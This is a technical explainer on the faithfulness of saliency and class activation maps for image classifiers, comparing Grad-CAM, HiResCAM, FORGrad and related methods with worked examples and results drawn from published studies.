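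The proof needs both the pooling and the linear layer, but people sometimes forget one of them. For instance, *Deep Weakly-Supervised Learning Methods for Classification and Localization in Histology Images* (2019) describes Grad-CAM as equivalent to CAM whenever the last layer is linear. This is true of the ResNets it tests because they also use pooling, but the equivalence fails without pooling.

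If several fully connected layers follow the pooling, as in MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, the gradient is still the same at every position, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still agree. But the score is no longer a plain sum over positions, so the map they agree on may not be exact. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared four CAM methods on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM gave very similar results, as expected from the algebra. Grad-CAM++ generally did worse and was unstable. It discards negative gradients before averaging, so it leaves out features that count against the class, and its map doesn't break down the score even on ResNet-50.

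The proof applies only to the feature maps that go directly into the pooling. In ResNet-50, these are the output of the last block, after the residual addition and the final ReLU. If software instead uses the output of the last convolution inside that block, the gradient passes through the ReLU and is no longer the same at every position, so the proof doesn't apply. Earlier blocks have the same problem.

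### One fully connected layer without pooling

Now suppose the head flattens the feature maps and applies a single fully connected layer, so that every position has its own weight. Take one 2×2 feature map and its weights for some class:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 4×3 + 2×(−1) = 10, plus the bias. The feature at the top left raised the score by 12, and the feature at the bottom right lowered it by 2.

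| | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 4 | 2 |
| Weight in the head | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 12 | −2 |
| HiResCAM | 12 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 1 |

Grad-CAM averages the four weights to (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. In the heatmap, the bottom right is half as bright as the top left, even though it lowered the class score. HiResCAM computes both contributions correctly. It is also correct for any other network that ends in one fully connected layer, because the gradient at each position equals the weight at that position.

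Grad-CAM's heatmap would be correct for a different network, one whose head averaged the feature map and gave the average a weight of 2. The score would then be 3, with the top left contributing 2 and the bottom right 1. In general, when the head is one fully connected layer, Grad-CAM produces the heatmap that would be correct if all the weights of each feature map were replaced with their mean. The size of the error depends on how much the weights vary from place to place. If the weights in the example were 3 and −3, their mean would be zero and Grad-CAM would show nothing, though the feature would still add 6 to the score.

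### Several fully connected layers

Draelos and Carin prove nothing for a head like VGG-16's, either for Grad-CAM or for their own method.

For a given image, each hidden unit in the head is either on or off. As long as that pattern holds, the head is a linear function of the feature maps, and the HiResCAM values still add up to the score, apart from a constant due to the biases. But the pattern depends on the features. HiResCAM measures how the score responds to small changes around the current feature values, which may be a poor guide to how the score would change as a feature rose from zero to its current value.

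Two small heads show what can go wrong. Each looks at a single feature value a, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide.

- **A feature that mattered gets nothing.** Two fully connected layers are enough to compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a), the toy function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against saliency maps. Where its output has gone flat, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are blank too.
- **A feature that lowered the score gets credit.** Let the head compute 2·ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(a). At a = 1.5 the score is −0.5, while without the feature it would be 0. The gradient is +1, so both methods give the feature a positive value of 1.5.

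Maps for VGG-16 may still usually be right, but algebra alone can't rule out errors. With any head, HiResCAM leaves a grid position blank if the head ignores it completely, because the gradient there is zero. Grad-CAM can highlight such a position because it averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid and applies that average at every position.

Draelos and Carin know of no class-specific, gradient-based method that is guaranteed to show what the classifier computed for every convolutional network. For sensitive applications, they recommend CAM with a pooled head or HiResCAM with a head of one fully connected layer.

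### How far Grad-CAM strays on real photographs

Draelos and Carin measured the difference between the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which annotators have outlined objects of 20 classes. The two methods give the same map on a standard ResNet or DenseNet, so Draelos and Carin took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, removed the pooling, and added one new convolution and one fully connected layer. They trained these networks on 7,087 images with labels only and compared the maps on 1,449 other images.

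The correct contributions are known for such a head, so each map's distance from them can be measured. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the DenseNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, as the theorem guarantees. A distance of 3 has no obvious meaning by itself, so the Grad-CAM figures are informative mainly because they are never close to zero.

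Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlined objects slightly better. The measure was intersection over union, the area that the map and the object share divided by the area that they cover together:

| | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |

Draelos and Carin showed 42 crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without naming the methods, and collected five answers to each of three questions. In 18 of the 20 classes, workers more often chose Grad-CAM as the map more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers favored Grad-CAM and 13% favored the other map, with the rest seeing no difference. Workers also judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger in 16 classes.

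So the less faithful map looked better and localised objects better. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM highlights more than the network used, and since classifiers often rely on a small distinctive part of an object, the extra area tends to fall on the rest of the object. Grad-CAM is therefore a reasonable starting point for software that outlines objects, but overlap with the object is a bad test of whether a map shows what the network used.

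They do think overlap can be used to judge the network once a map is known to be exact. If an exact map for "train" falls on the tracks, the network uses the tracks. They take the low overlaps in their experiment as a sign that both networks relied partly on backgrounds. They may be right, but a coarse grid would also lower the overlap, especially for thin objects such as bicycles, which scored about 15%.

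The same averaging can mislead doctors. Draelos and Carin found cases in chest CT scans where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs as evidence for a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist looking at the Grad-CAM map could wrongly conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests Grad-CAM on networks that provably ignore part of the image, so anything a map highlights in that part is an error.

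Their theorem concerns a small untrained network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one fully connected layer. They set to zero all the weights that connect the lower half of the feature maps to the score, and drew the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) satisfies

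$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

where h×w is the size of the feature maps, h′×w′ is their size after pooling, and m is the patch of the image that the position responds to. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, in the lower half as well as the upper.

The theorem's bound is the same for both halves of the image, so it shows that Grad-CAM does not distinguish the half that the network uses from the half that it ignores. The theorem is a little weaker than it sounds, though, because the bound is on an average over random networks. In any one of them, a given position is as likely to be blank as highlighted, because a random set of head weights is exactly as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs turns a positive Grad-CAM value into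 a negative one, which the final ReLU sets to zero. The average is positive because the ReLU removes the negative values.

Training might have fixed this, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a realistic network on ImageNet. It resembled VGG-16 without the last max pooling. In the first fully connected layer, they set every weight attached to the lower 9 of the grid's 14 rows to zero and kept it there during training. The receptive fields of the upper rows extend into the lower part of the image, but the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels cannot affect the output. This dead zone covers 24% of the image. The network was still a usable classifier, with 66.5% accuracy on validation images, against 71.5% for an identical network without the zeroed weights.

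They then made two sets of 100 pictures with an animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. Each picture in one set joined pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and the image generator DALL·E 3 made the other set. Their measure divides the L2 norm of the map inside the dead zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the L2 norm of the whole map. The correct value is 0. A uniform map would score about 49 on the scale below, since √(54/224) ≈ 0.49.

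| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's squared intensity lies in the dead zone. Most of the highlight is in areas that could have influenced the classifier, but a viewer would still see some on an animal that had no influence. The scores varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs.

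Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are useful comparisons because they don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM, for example, removes one feature map at a time and uses the fall in the score as that map's weight. This correctly measures the feature map's total effect, but the method then spreads the weight over every position where the feature is active. The fault therefore comes from giving each feature map a single weight when the head processes its positions differently, rather than from the gradient.

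The experiment used an artificial head that ignores nine whole rows, which the head of an ordinary VGG-16 doesn't do. It shows that Grad-CAM can fail badly on a trained network with ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't measure the size of the error on the VGG-16 that people download.

### Average pooling against max pooling in the head

Some networks summarise each feature map by its largest value instead of its mean. In the earlier example, the feature map has values 4 and 2. If its maximum has a weight of 1, the score is 4 and comes from the top left alone. The gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to ¼, so it assigns 1 to the top left and 0.5 to the bottom right, although deleting the bottom right would not change the score. HiResCAM assigns 4 and 0. These values add up to the score, but they don't always equal the effect of deleting a position. Blanking the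 top left would lower the score by 2, not 4, because the maximum would then be the 2 at the bottom right.

By this reasoning, average pooling is the better head for Grad-CAM, but the published comparisons measured localisation. Zhou and colleagues compared the two heads on GoogLeNet. *Object Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (Gudi, van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2017) compared them on small handwritten digits placed in a larger blank image, and on PASCAL VOC with a network based on VGG-16.

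| Test | Average pooling | Max pooling | Better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 localisation error | 56.40% | 57.78% | average |
| ImageNet, top-5 localisation error | 43.00% | 45.26% | average |
| Digits, finding a point on the object | 82.3 | 98.9 | max |
| Digits, finding the object's extent | 79.1 | 69.5 | average |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, detection | 15.6 | 25.9 | max |
| PASCAL VOC 2012, detection | 19.3 | 22.6 | max |

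(The last four rows give mean average precision, where higher is better.)

Both groups attribute the difference to what raises the score during training. With average pooling, the network has to respond to as much of the object as it can, whereas with max pooling it only needs to respond strongly to one distinctive part. The digit results fit this explanation well. On PASCAL VOC, Gudi and colleagues found that maps from max pooling stayed inside the object but missed much of it, while maps from average pooling spilled far into the background.

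It is less clear why average pooling localized objects better than max pooling on ImageNet but worse on PASCAL VOC. The two studies used different networks, images and methods of drawing a box around the highlight. They also pooled at different stages. Zhou and colleagues pooled each feature map and then weighted the results, while Gudi and colleagues combined the feature maps into one map for the class and then pooled that. The order makes no difference with average pooling, but with max pooling it produces two different classifiers. Many positions may contribute to the score if each feature map is pooled first, because the maxima can come from different places, whereas a single position determines the score if the maps are combined first. The difference on ImageNet was also small, at 1.4 points of top-1 localization error, and the max-pooled network was slightly less accurate as a classifier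 too (35.6% error against 35.0%).

Neither extreme seems best for finding objects. Gudi and colleagues' compromise averages over windows of several sizes, takes the maximum for each size and averages the maxima. It beat both heads on PASCAL VOC, scoring 27.5 on the 2007 set and 25.4 on the 2012 set. *Global Weighted Average Pooling Bridges Pixel-level Localization and Image-level Classification* (2018) replaces the plain mean with a weighted one whose weights the network learns, and reports a top-1 localisation error of 54.99% for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. Both designs treat positions unequally, so Grad-CAM loses the guarantee it has with a plain average and can become less exact even when localisation improves.

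Giving VGG-16 a pooled head to make its maps exact lowers its accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on the ordinary VGG-16 with CAM on a version that Zhou's group had retrained with average pooling. The classification error was 30.38% for the ordinary network and 33.40% for the pooled one. The localisation errors were almost equal, at 56.51% and 57.20%.

### What the final ReLU hides

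CAM, as Zhou's group defined it, keeps negative values. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets them to zero, so the equivalence on ResNet-50 strictly holds only before the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted only features that positively influence the class, and expected negative positions to belong to other classes in the image. Removing the ReLU raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

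This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but the ReLU also removes negative contributions from the explanation. A blank area on the finished map can mean that a position had no effect or that it was strong evidence against the class. Suppose one image has contributions of +12 and −2, and another has +12 and −11. Their scores are 10 and 1, yet both maps show the same bright spot at full intensity. Someone investigating why a network nearly missed a tumour would want to see the large negative contribution that lowered the second score.

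Even without the ReLU, the finished map can also hide competition between classes, because Grad-CAM explains only one logit. If a pointed ear adds 5 to the logit for "husky" and 7 to the logit for "wolf", the map shows the ear as evidence for "husky", although it makes "husky" less likely relative to "wolf". Eshghi and colleagues describe Finer-CAM, a method that explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. With a pooled linear head, this explanation is still exact, because the difference between two logits is also a sum over positions, with the difference between the two classes' weights in place of $w_k^c$.

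### Exact over grid positions, not over pixels

The proof applies only to the grid of positions in the last feature maps. For ResNet-50, it guarantees that Grad-CAM shows how much each of the 49 positions added to the logit. Grad-CAM doesn't identify which pixels produced the features at those positions, and these pixels can lie well outside the square that the enlarged map highlights.

In the network with the dead zone, only the top 5 of the 14 grid rows feed the head, so HiResCAM is blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image. But only 24% of the image has no influence on the score. The other 37% that HiResCAM leaves blank can change the score through the receptive fields of the upper rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues regard this as a defect of HiResCAM. It is also to be expected of a method that describes the head exactly and leaves out the layers before it.

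Grad-CAM scored only 0.236 on ResNet-50 in the single-deletion test by Hesse and colleagues, even though it is provably exact on that network up to its final ReLU. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only how the head used the features, while the test measures how the whole network used the image. Deleting a patch of pixels changes the features at many grid positions at once, including positions well outside the patch, which helps to explain the low score.

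## What do pooling and striding do to gradient saliency maps?

The gradient behind a saliency map passes back through every layer that shrinks the image, whereas Grad-CAM stops at the last feature maps and avoids most of those layers. In ResNet-50, the gradient spreads from a 7×7 grid to 224×224 pixels, and the resulting map usually looks like noise with a faint outline of the object. Some researchers treat the noise as a fault and filter it out, while others suspect that it accurately reflects how the network behaves. Pooling and striding cause much of it, through a mechanism simple enough to work out by hand.

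### Pooling in reverse

Suppose a pooling layer looks at a 2×2 window of values, and a gradient of 8 arrives at its output on the way back:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient through average pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient through max pooling | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average pooling over a 2×2 window outputs the mean of the four values, so each value receives a quarter of the gradient. Max pooling outputs only the largest value. If that is a 5 in the top left, the top left receives all of the gradient and the other three values receive none.

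Both gradients are correct, but the one from max pooling can change abruptly. If the value at the top right rose from 4 to 5.1, the whole gradient would jump one position to the right. Two photographs that look the same to a person can therefore have visibly different saliency maps.

During backpropagation, each of VGG-16's five 2×2 max pooling layers leaves at least three quarters of its input positions with a gradient of zero. The 3×3 convolutions that the gradient passes through next spread each nonzero value to neighbouring positions, which fills the gaps unevenly, and the next max pooling layer then creates new gaps.

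### Striding in reverse

A convolution with a stride of two disturbs the gradient even though it doesn't pick a maximum. Take a single row of pixels x and a filter with three weights, so that output number j is

$$y_j = w_{-1}\,x_{2j-1} + w_0\,x_{2j} + w_1\,x_{2j+1}$$

If the gradient arriving at each output is $g_j$, the pixels receive

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{2j}} = w_0\, g_j, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{2j+1}} = w_1\, g_j + w_{-1}\, g_{j+1}$$

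An even-numbered pixel has one path to the output, through the middle weight, and an odd-numbered pixel has two paths, through the outer weights. With a 3×3 filter on an image, a pixel has one, two or four paths depending on its position. If every weight and every arriving gradient equals 1, the gradient looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

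Pooling and striding can produce the checkerboard pattern that many papers describe in gradient saliency maps. The weights of a trained network make the pattern less regular, but it still tends to repeat every two positions, and it stays fixed to the grid when the object in the photograph moves.

Striding can produce uneven gradients even when every pixel has the same number of paths to the output. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. With a stride of two, each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, so one pixel in each 2×2 block gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get 1.

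Larger filters with a stride of two cover pixels more evenly. ResNet-50's first convolution is 7×7, which gives each pixel 9, 12 or 16 paths per filter, so no pixel has twice as many paths as another. ResNet-34 starts with the same kind of convolution, which may be why Herdt and colleagues saw no strong checkerboard in maps computed at its input, though they did see one in maps computed at its hidden layers.

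In the extreme case, a 1×1 filter with a stride of two reads only one position in four, so the other three quarters get no gradient along that path (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023, *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*). ResNet-50 has such filters on the bypasses around the blocks that shrink the grid. In many versions, the skipped positions still get some gradient because a 3×3 filter in the block itself reaches them. But in the Keras software library's implementation of the original ResNet-50, the block also begins with a 1×1 filter with a stride of two, which skips the same positions. Three quarters of the previous block's output values then have no effect on the class score, so a map of that layer would correctly have holes at those positions, even though they would look like an error.

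### Tracing the high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues measured how much of this fine-grained pattern maps contain, using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to broad patches of light and dark, and a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel has the highest possible frequency. They computed the strength of each frequency, averaged it over all directions and over 1,000 images, and fitted a straight line to the result. The more steeply the line slopes downward, the less fine detail the maps have. Saliency maps and maps from other white-box methods had stronger high frequencies than maps from black-box methods such as RISE, with Grad-CAM in between.

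Muzellec and colleagues then measured the gradient at every layer of a ResNet-50. High-frequency power jumped where the grid changes size and stayed fairly stable inside each block. An untrained network with random weights showed much the same pattern, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. A version with average pooling had clearly less high-frequency power. They concluded that max pooling is a primary source of the noise.

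That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the network they used. They name it as ResNet50V2, a later variant that puts normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. It has only one ordinary max pooling layer, with a 3×3 window, just after the first convolution, yet they report jumps at max pooling operations between the blocks. The Keras code may explain this, because it includes three more layers called max pooling, on the bypasses at the ends of the first three groups of blocks. Their windows are 1×1, so each maximum is taken over a single value, and the layers only drop three quarters of the positions, exactly like a 1×1 filter with a stride of two.

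Muzellec and colleagues don't say whether they used the Keras version, but the layer names in their paper match it. If they did, the jumps between blocks come from striding. Their swap to average pooling doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because they replaced the strided convolutions at the same time. They also warn that slopes from grids of different sizes are not comparable, so the difference between the original and modified networks at the same layer is better evidence than the jumps between blocks.

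VGG-16 allows a cleaner test because only its pooling layers shrink the grid. Here too, high-frequency power rose sharply at every max pooling layer, in both trained and untrained networks. The trained convolutions between those layers smoothed the gradient again. Average pooling reduced the high frequencies. Since both kinds of pooling had the same stride, the difference must arise because max pooling sends the gradient to a single position, while average pooling spreads it across the window.

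Reducing the stride of VGG-16's max pooling from two to one made each pooling layer add less high-frequency power, although it still picked a maximum in every window. Increasing the stride from two to four made little difference. So both taking the maximum and striding contribute, and striding is probably more important in ResNet-50, which has only one max pooling layer.

### Filtering the gradient

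If the high frequencies are noise, removing them should improve the map. Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, computes the gradient, deletes every frequency above a cut-off, and builds the attribution map as usual. For each network and attribution method, they try a range of cut-offs on 1,280 images and keep the one with the highest insertion score minus deletion score.

The table shows the scores on a different set of 1,280 images, before and after filtering. VarGrad and SquareGrad are variants of SmoothGrad that take the variance and the mean square, respectively, of the gradients for noisy copies of the image. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022, and ViT is a vision transformer.

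| Method | ResNet-50 (V2) | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.34 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
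| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Average gain | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| RISE, no filtering | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Filtering helps most methods on ResNet-50 and takes little compute. A filtered SmoothGrad map scores 0.37, compared with 0.41 for RISE, and takes less than a tenth of the time. The improvement is less consistent than Muzellec and colleagues claim, because a few scores fall, most noticeably that of Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt.

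ConvNeXt has no max pooling, yet it gains about as much from filtering as ResNet-50, so max pooling can't be the only reason that filtering helps. ConvNeXt does shrink its grid with strided convolutions, which fits the idea that striding matters too. The transformer gains less, and Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to its lack of max pooling and striding. But it still gains something, and its first layer is arguably a strided convolution, because it applies the same weights to each separate patch of the image. I would be cautious about these comparisons, because they measure how much a score rises after filtering rather than where the high frequencies arise, and almost every method scores close to zero on ConvNeXt before filtering.

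In Muzellec and colleagues' example with Input×Gradient on ResNet-50, the best filter cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. That keeps fewer than 1% of the gradient's frequency components, so the filtered gradient is closer in detail to Grad-CAM's 7×7 grid than to the original image. Any sharp edges in the finished map come from multiplying the filtered gradient by the image.

The best cut-off differs between ResNets of different depths and between methods on the same network, so a fixed value will sometimes be wrong. Xplique, a software library that includes FORGrad, uses a default cut-off of 15 and filters the finished map instead of the gradient. Muzellec and colleagues also tested filtering the finished map and found that it helped some methods less than filtering the gradient did. SmoothGrad's score rose from 0.23 to 0.32 when they filtered the map, compared with 0.37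 when they filtered the gradient.

### Is the noise an artefact?

The gradient is the exact derivative of the class score, so its high frequencies reflect the network's actual sensitivity to each pixel. If a pixel has a large gradient because four paths lead from it to the next layer, the network is more sensitive to that pixel than to its neighbour. Muzellec and colleagues call these high frequencies artefacts, but they are not artefacts in the usual sense of something the measuring instrument has added.

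The same is true of whole patterns. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of the gradient gives the derivative of the output with respect to each wave in the image. So if a saliency map has a lot of power at some high frequency, adding a faint wave of that frequency to the photograph will change the score more than adding an equally faint wave at a frequency where the map has little power. The score can change even if a person can't see the added wave.

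Muzellec and colleagues have a counterargument. The gradient is supposed to predict how the score changes when the image changes slightly:

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

They found that a filtered gradient predicts this nearly as well as the full one, and much better than a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise. They infer that the high frequencies carry little information. But the result depends on the choice of image change ε. A smooth change interacts only with the smooth part of the gradient, so the filtered gradient predicts its effect as well as the full one does. The filtered gradient would wrongly predict that a fine checkerboard change has no effect.

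A toy classifier with score 4x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels, illustrates the disagreement. The gradient is 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. Smoothing replaces both values with their mean, 1.

| Change to the image | True change in score | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels rise by 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only x₁ rises by 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Only x₂ rises by 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

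The smoothed map is accurate for a region as a whole but not for the individual pixels in it. Most people who look at a saliency map want to know about regions, such as an ear or a wheel, and neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the detail that filtering removes is correct but unhelpful to them. Someone studying how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier would need that detail.

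Saliency maps may also be noisy for reasons other than pooling and striding. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) list three earlier hypotheses: the noise may accurately reflect what the network does, it may come from gradients that change abruptly when ReLUs turn on or off or max pooling selects a different input, or important features may have small gradients because the score no longer changes much as they get stronger. Kim and colleagues propose a fourth, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs and carry gradient back to unimportant parts of the image. Very deep networks may also have noisier gradients regardless of pooling.

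Kim and colleagues tested whether the noise in saliency maps reflects what the network uses to classify an image. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after covering the upper left corner of every training image with a 10×10 patch of random values. The patch contained no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps still highlighted it. They conclude that saliency maps can highlight pixels that are irrelevant to the classification.

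The experiment shows that a saliency map can mark pixels that are useless for the task, but not that those pixels had no effect on the network's output. Training puts little pressure on a network to reduce its response to a random corner to exactly zero, and any remaining response will appear in the gradient. The map could therefore be accurately showing a small response to useless pixels.

In a second, more informative experiment, they deleted features at intermediate layers, in random order, for 100 correctly classified images, and measured the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. Deleting features on the object reduced the gap much more than deleting features in the background. On visual inspection, though, the network seemed to keep background features about as readily as object features. This supports a middle position, in which the network is sensitive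 to the background but the background contributes little to the decision. The static in a saliency map would then accurately show that sensitivity, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much the background contributes.

### Replacing the strided layers

Herdt and colleagues instead removed a source of the checkerboard from the network itself. Their "bilinear surrogate" replaces each strided convolution except the first with a stride-one 3×3 convolution, a bilinear downsampling that shrinks the grid by blending neighbouring values, and another stride-one 3×3 convolution. They trained each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output and left the rest of the network unchanged.

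They also tried two versions that need no training. At each strided layer, the backward hook averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by up to one position in each direction, without changing the network's predictions. The forward hook runs the layer on four shifted inputs and averages the outputs, which does change the predictions.

| | Original | Bilinear surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
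|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 accuracy | 76.15% | 76.05% | 76.15% | 73.00% |
| ResNet-34 accuracy | 73.29% | 73.12% | 73.29% | 53.25% |
| Reduction in noise, ResNet-50 | – | 8.2% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| Change in insertion score | – | +2.1% | +0.8% | −7.0% |
| Change in deletion score | – | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

(The noise measure is total variation, the amount by which neighbouring values differ, for plain gradients averaged over layers. The last two rows are averages over three ImageNet networks and their hidden layers, using DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a blank image. A higher deletion score is worse.)

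The surrogate is nearly as accurate as the original and has smoother maps, but its insertion score is barely better and its deletion score is worse. Herdt and colleagues suspect that the original network weights some positions more than others because of its strides, and so relies on fewer pixels, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. If they are right, the checkerboard at least partly reflects how the original network uses the image.

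The backward hook is the riskier choice because it produces a smooth map for a network whose true gradient isn't smooth. The surrogate's map is the surrogate's true gradient, so if the surrogate is deployed, the map explains the network that makes the decisions. If the surrogate is used only to make better-looking maps of the original network, those maps may not explain the original. The two networks make similar predictions on photographs, but their gradients differ, which suggests that they respond differently to fine patterns that photographs rarely contain.

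### Guided backpropagation and the recovered photograph

A clean map may also have little to do with the network's decision. Guided backpropagation gives much crisper pictures than a saliency map, but *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) shows that the method essentially recovers part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the decision. The paper shows the same for DeconvNet, an older method that also discards negative gradients.

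Following the gradient back through the network shows roughly how this happens. Each ReLU blocks the gradient at features that were inactive in this image. In an ordinary saliency map, the active features receive a mixture of positive and negative gradients that depends on the class. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradients at every layer, so many active features end up with a positive gradient whichever class is chosen. Each of these features then adds its own pattern, such as an edge, to the map at the place where the network detected it. Max pooling sends the gradient back to the exact position of the strongest response, which adds noise to an ordinary saliency map but here helps make the picture sharp and convincing.

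Guided backpropagation scored 0.31 on ResNet-50 in Muzellec and colleagues' comparison, level with Grad-CAM and well above the saliency map's 0.18. Because guided backpropagation partly recovers the image, a score that ranks it so highly can't be a pure measure of fidelity. Muzellec and colleagues use the same score both to tune FORGrad and to report its success.

### Better scored or more faithful?

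Muzellec and colleagues checked whether their score favours smooth maps by testing two kinds of random map, one with a single smooth blob and one with the blob's pixels scattered over the image:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |
| Random smooth blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |

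Smoothness alone does not improve the score, which supports FORGrad. The same control explains why μFidelity, another of the paper's measures, hardly changed after filtering. Random scattered pixels scored 0.310 on μFidelity, against 0.390 for the saliency map and 0.140 for the blob, so it strongly favours noisy maps and is a poor test of whether filtering works.

In the deletion column, scattered random pixels do almost as well as the saliency map, presumably because deleting them damages the texture of the whole image. A filtered map loses this advantage. In a repeat of the main experiment with noise in place of the deleted pixels, filtering made the deletion score slightly worse for five of the seven methods. Nearly all of the benefit came from insertion. For the saliency map, the insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while the deletion score went from 0.08 to 0.09. Herdt and colleagues'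 surrogate also has better insertion and worse deletion scores.

This might mean that filtered maps are better at finding the right regions, or it might be an effect of their shape. Suppose two maps both mark a dog's head, one as a solid patch and the other as thousands of separate dots. Inserting the solid patch into a blank image gives the network a recognisable piece of a dog, while inserting the dots gives it very little. Random blobs can't reveal this effect, because most of them land in the wrong place. A fairer control would compare solid and scattered versions of a map known to be right.

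Another reason for caution is that a technique can make maps smoother and raise their insertion and deletion scores while lowering their fidelity on IDSDS, a test that avoids unfamiliar images. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* reports that SmoothGrad lowered the IDSDS score of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with, in line with earlier work by Hooker and colleagues. On Muzellec and colleagues' score, however, SmoothGrad reached 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the plain saliency map.

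This doesn't refute FORGrad, though, because SmoothGrad and FORGrad do different things. When two values in a max pooling window are nearly equal, SmoothGrad's noise makes each of them the maximum some of the time, so the averaged gradient is shared between them, much as in average pooling. A checkerboard caused by strides depends on fixed weights, so much of it should survive the averaging. In a purely linear network, SmoothGrad would leave the gradient unchanged, while FORGrad would still remove the fine detail.

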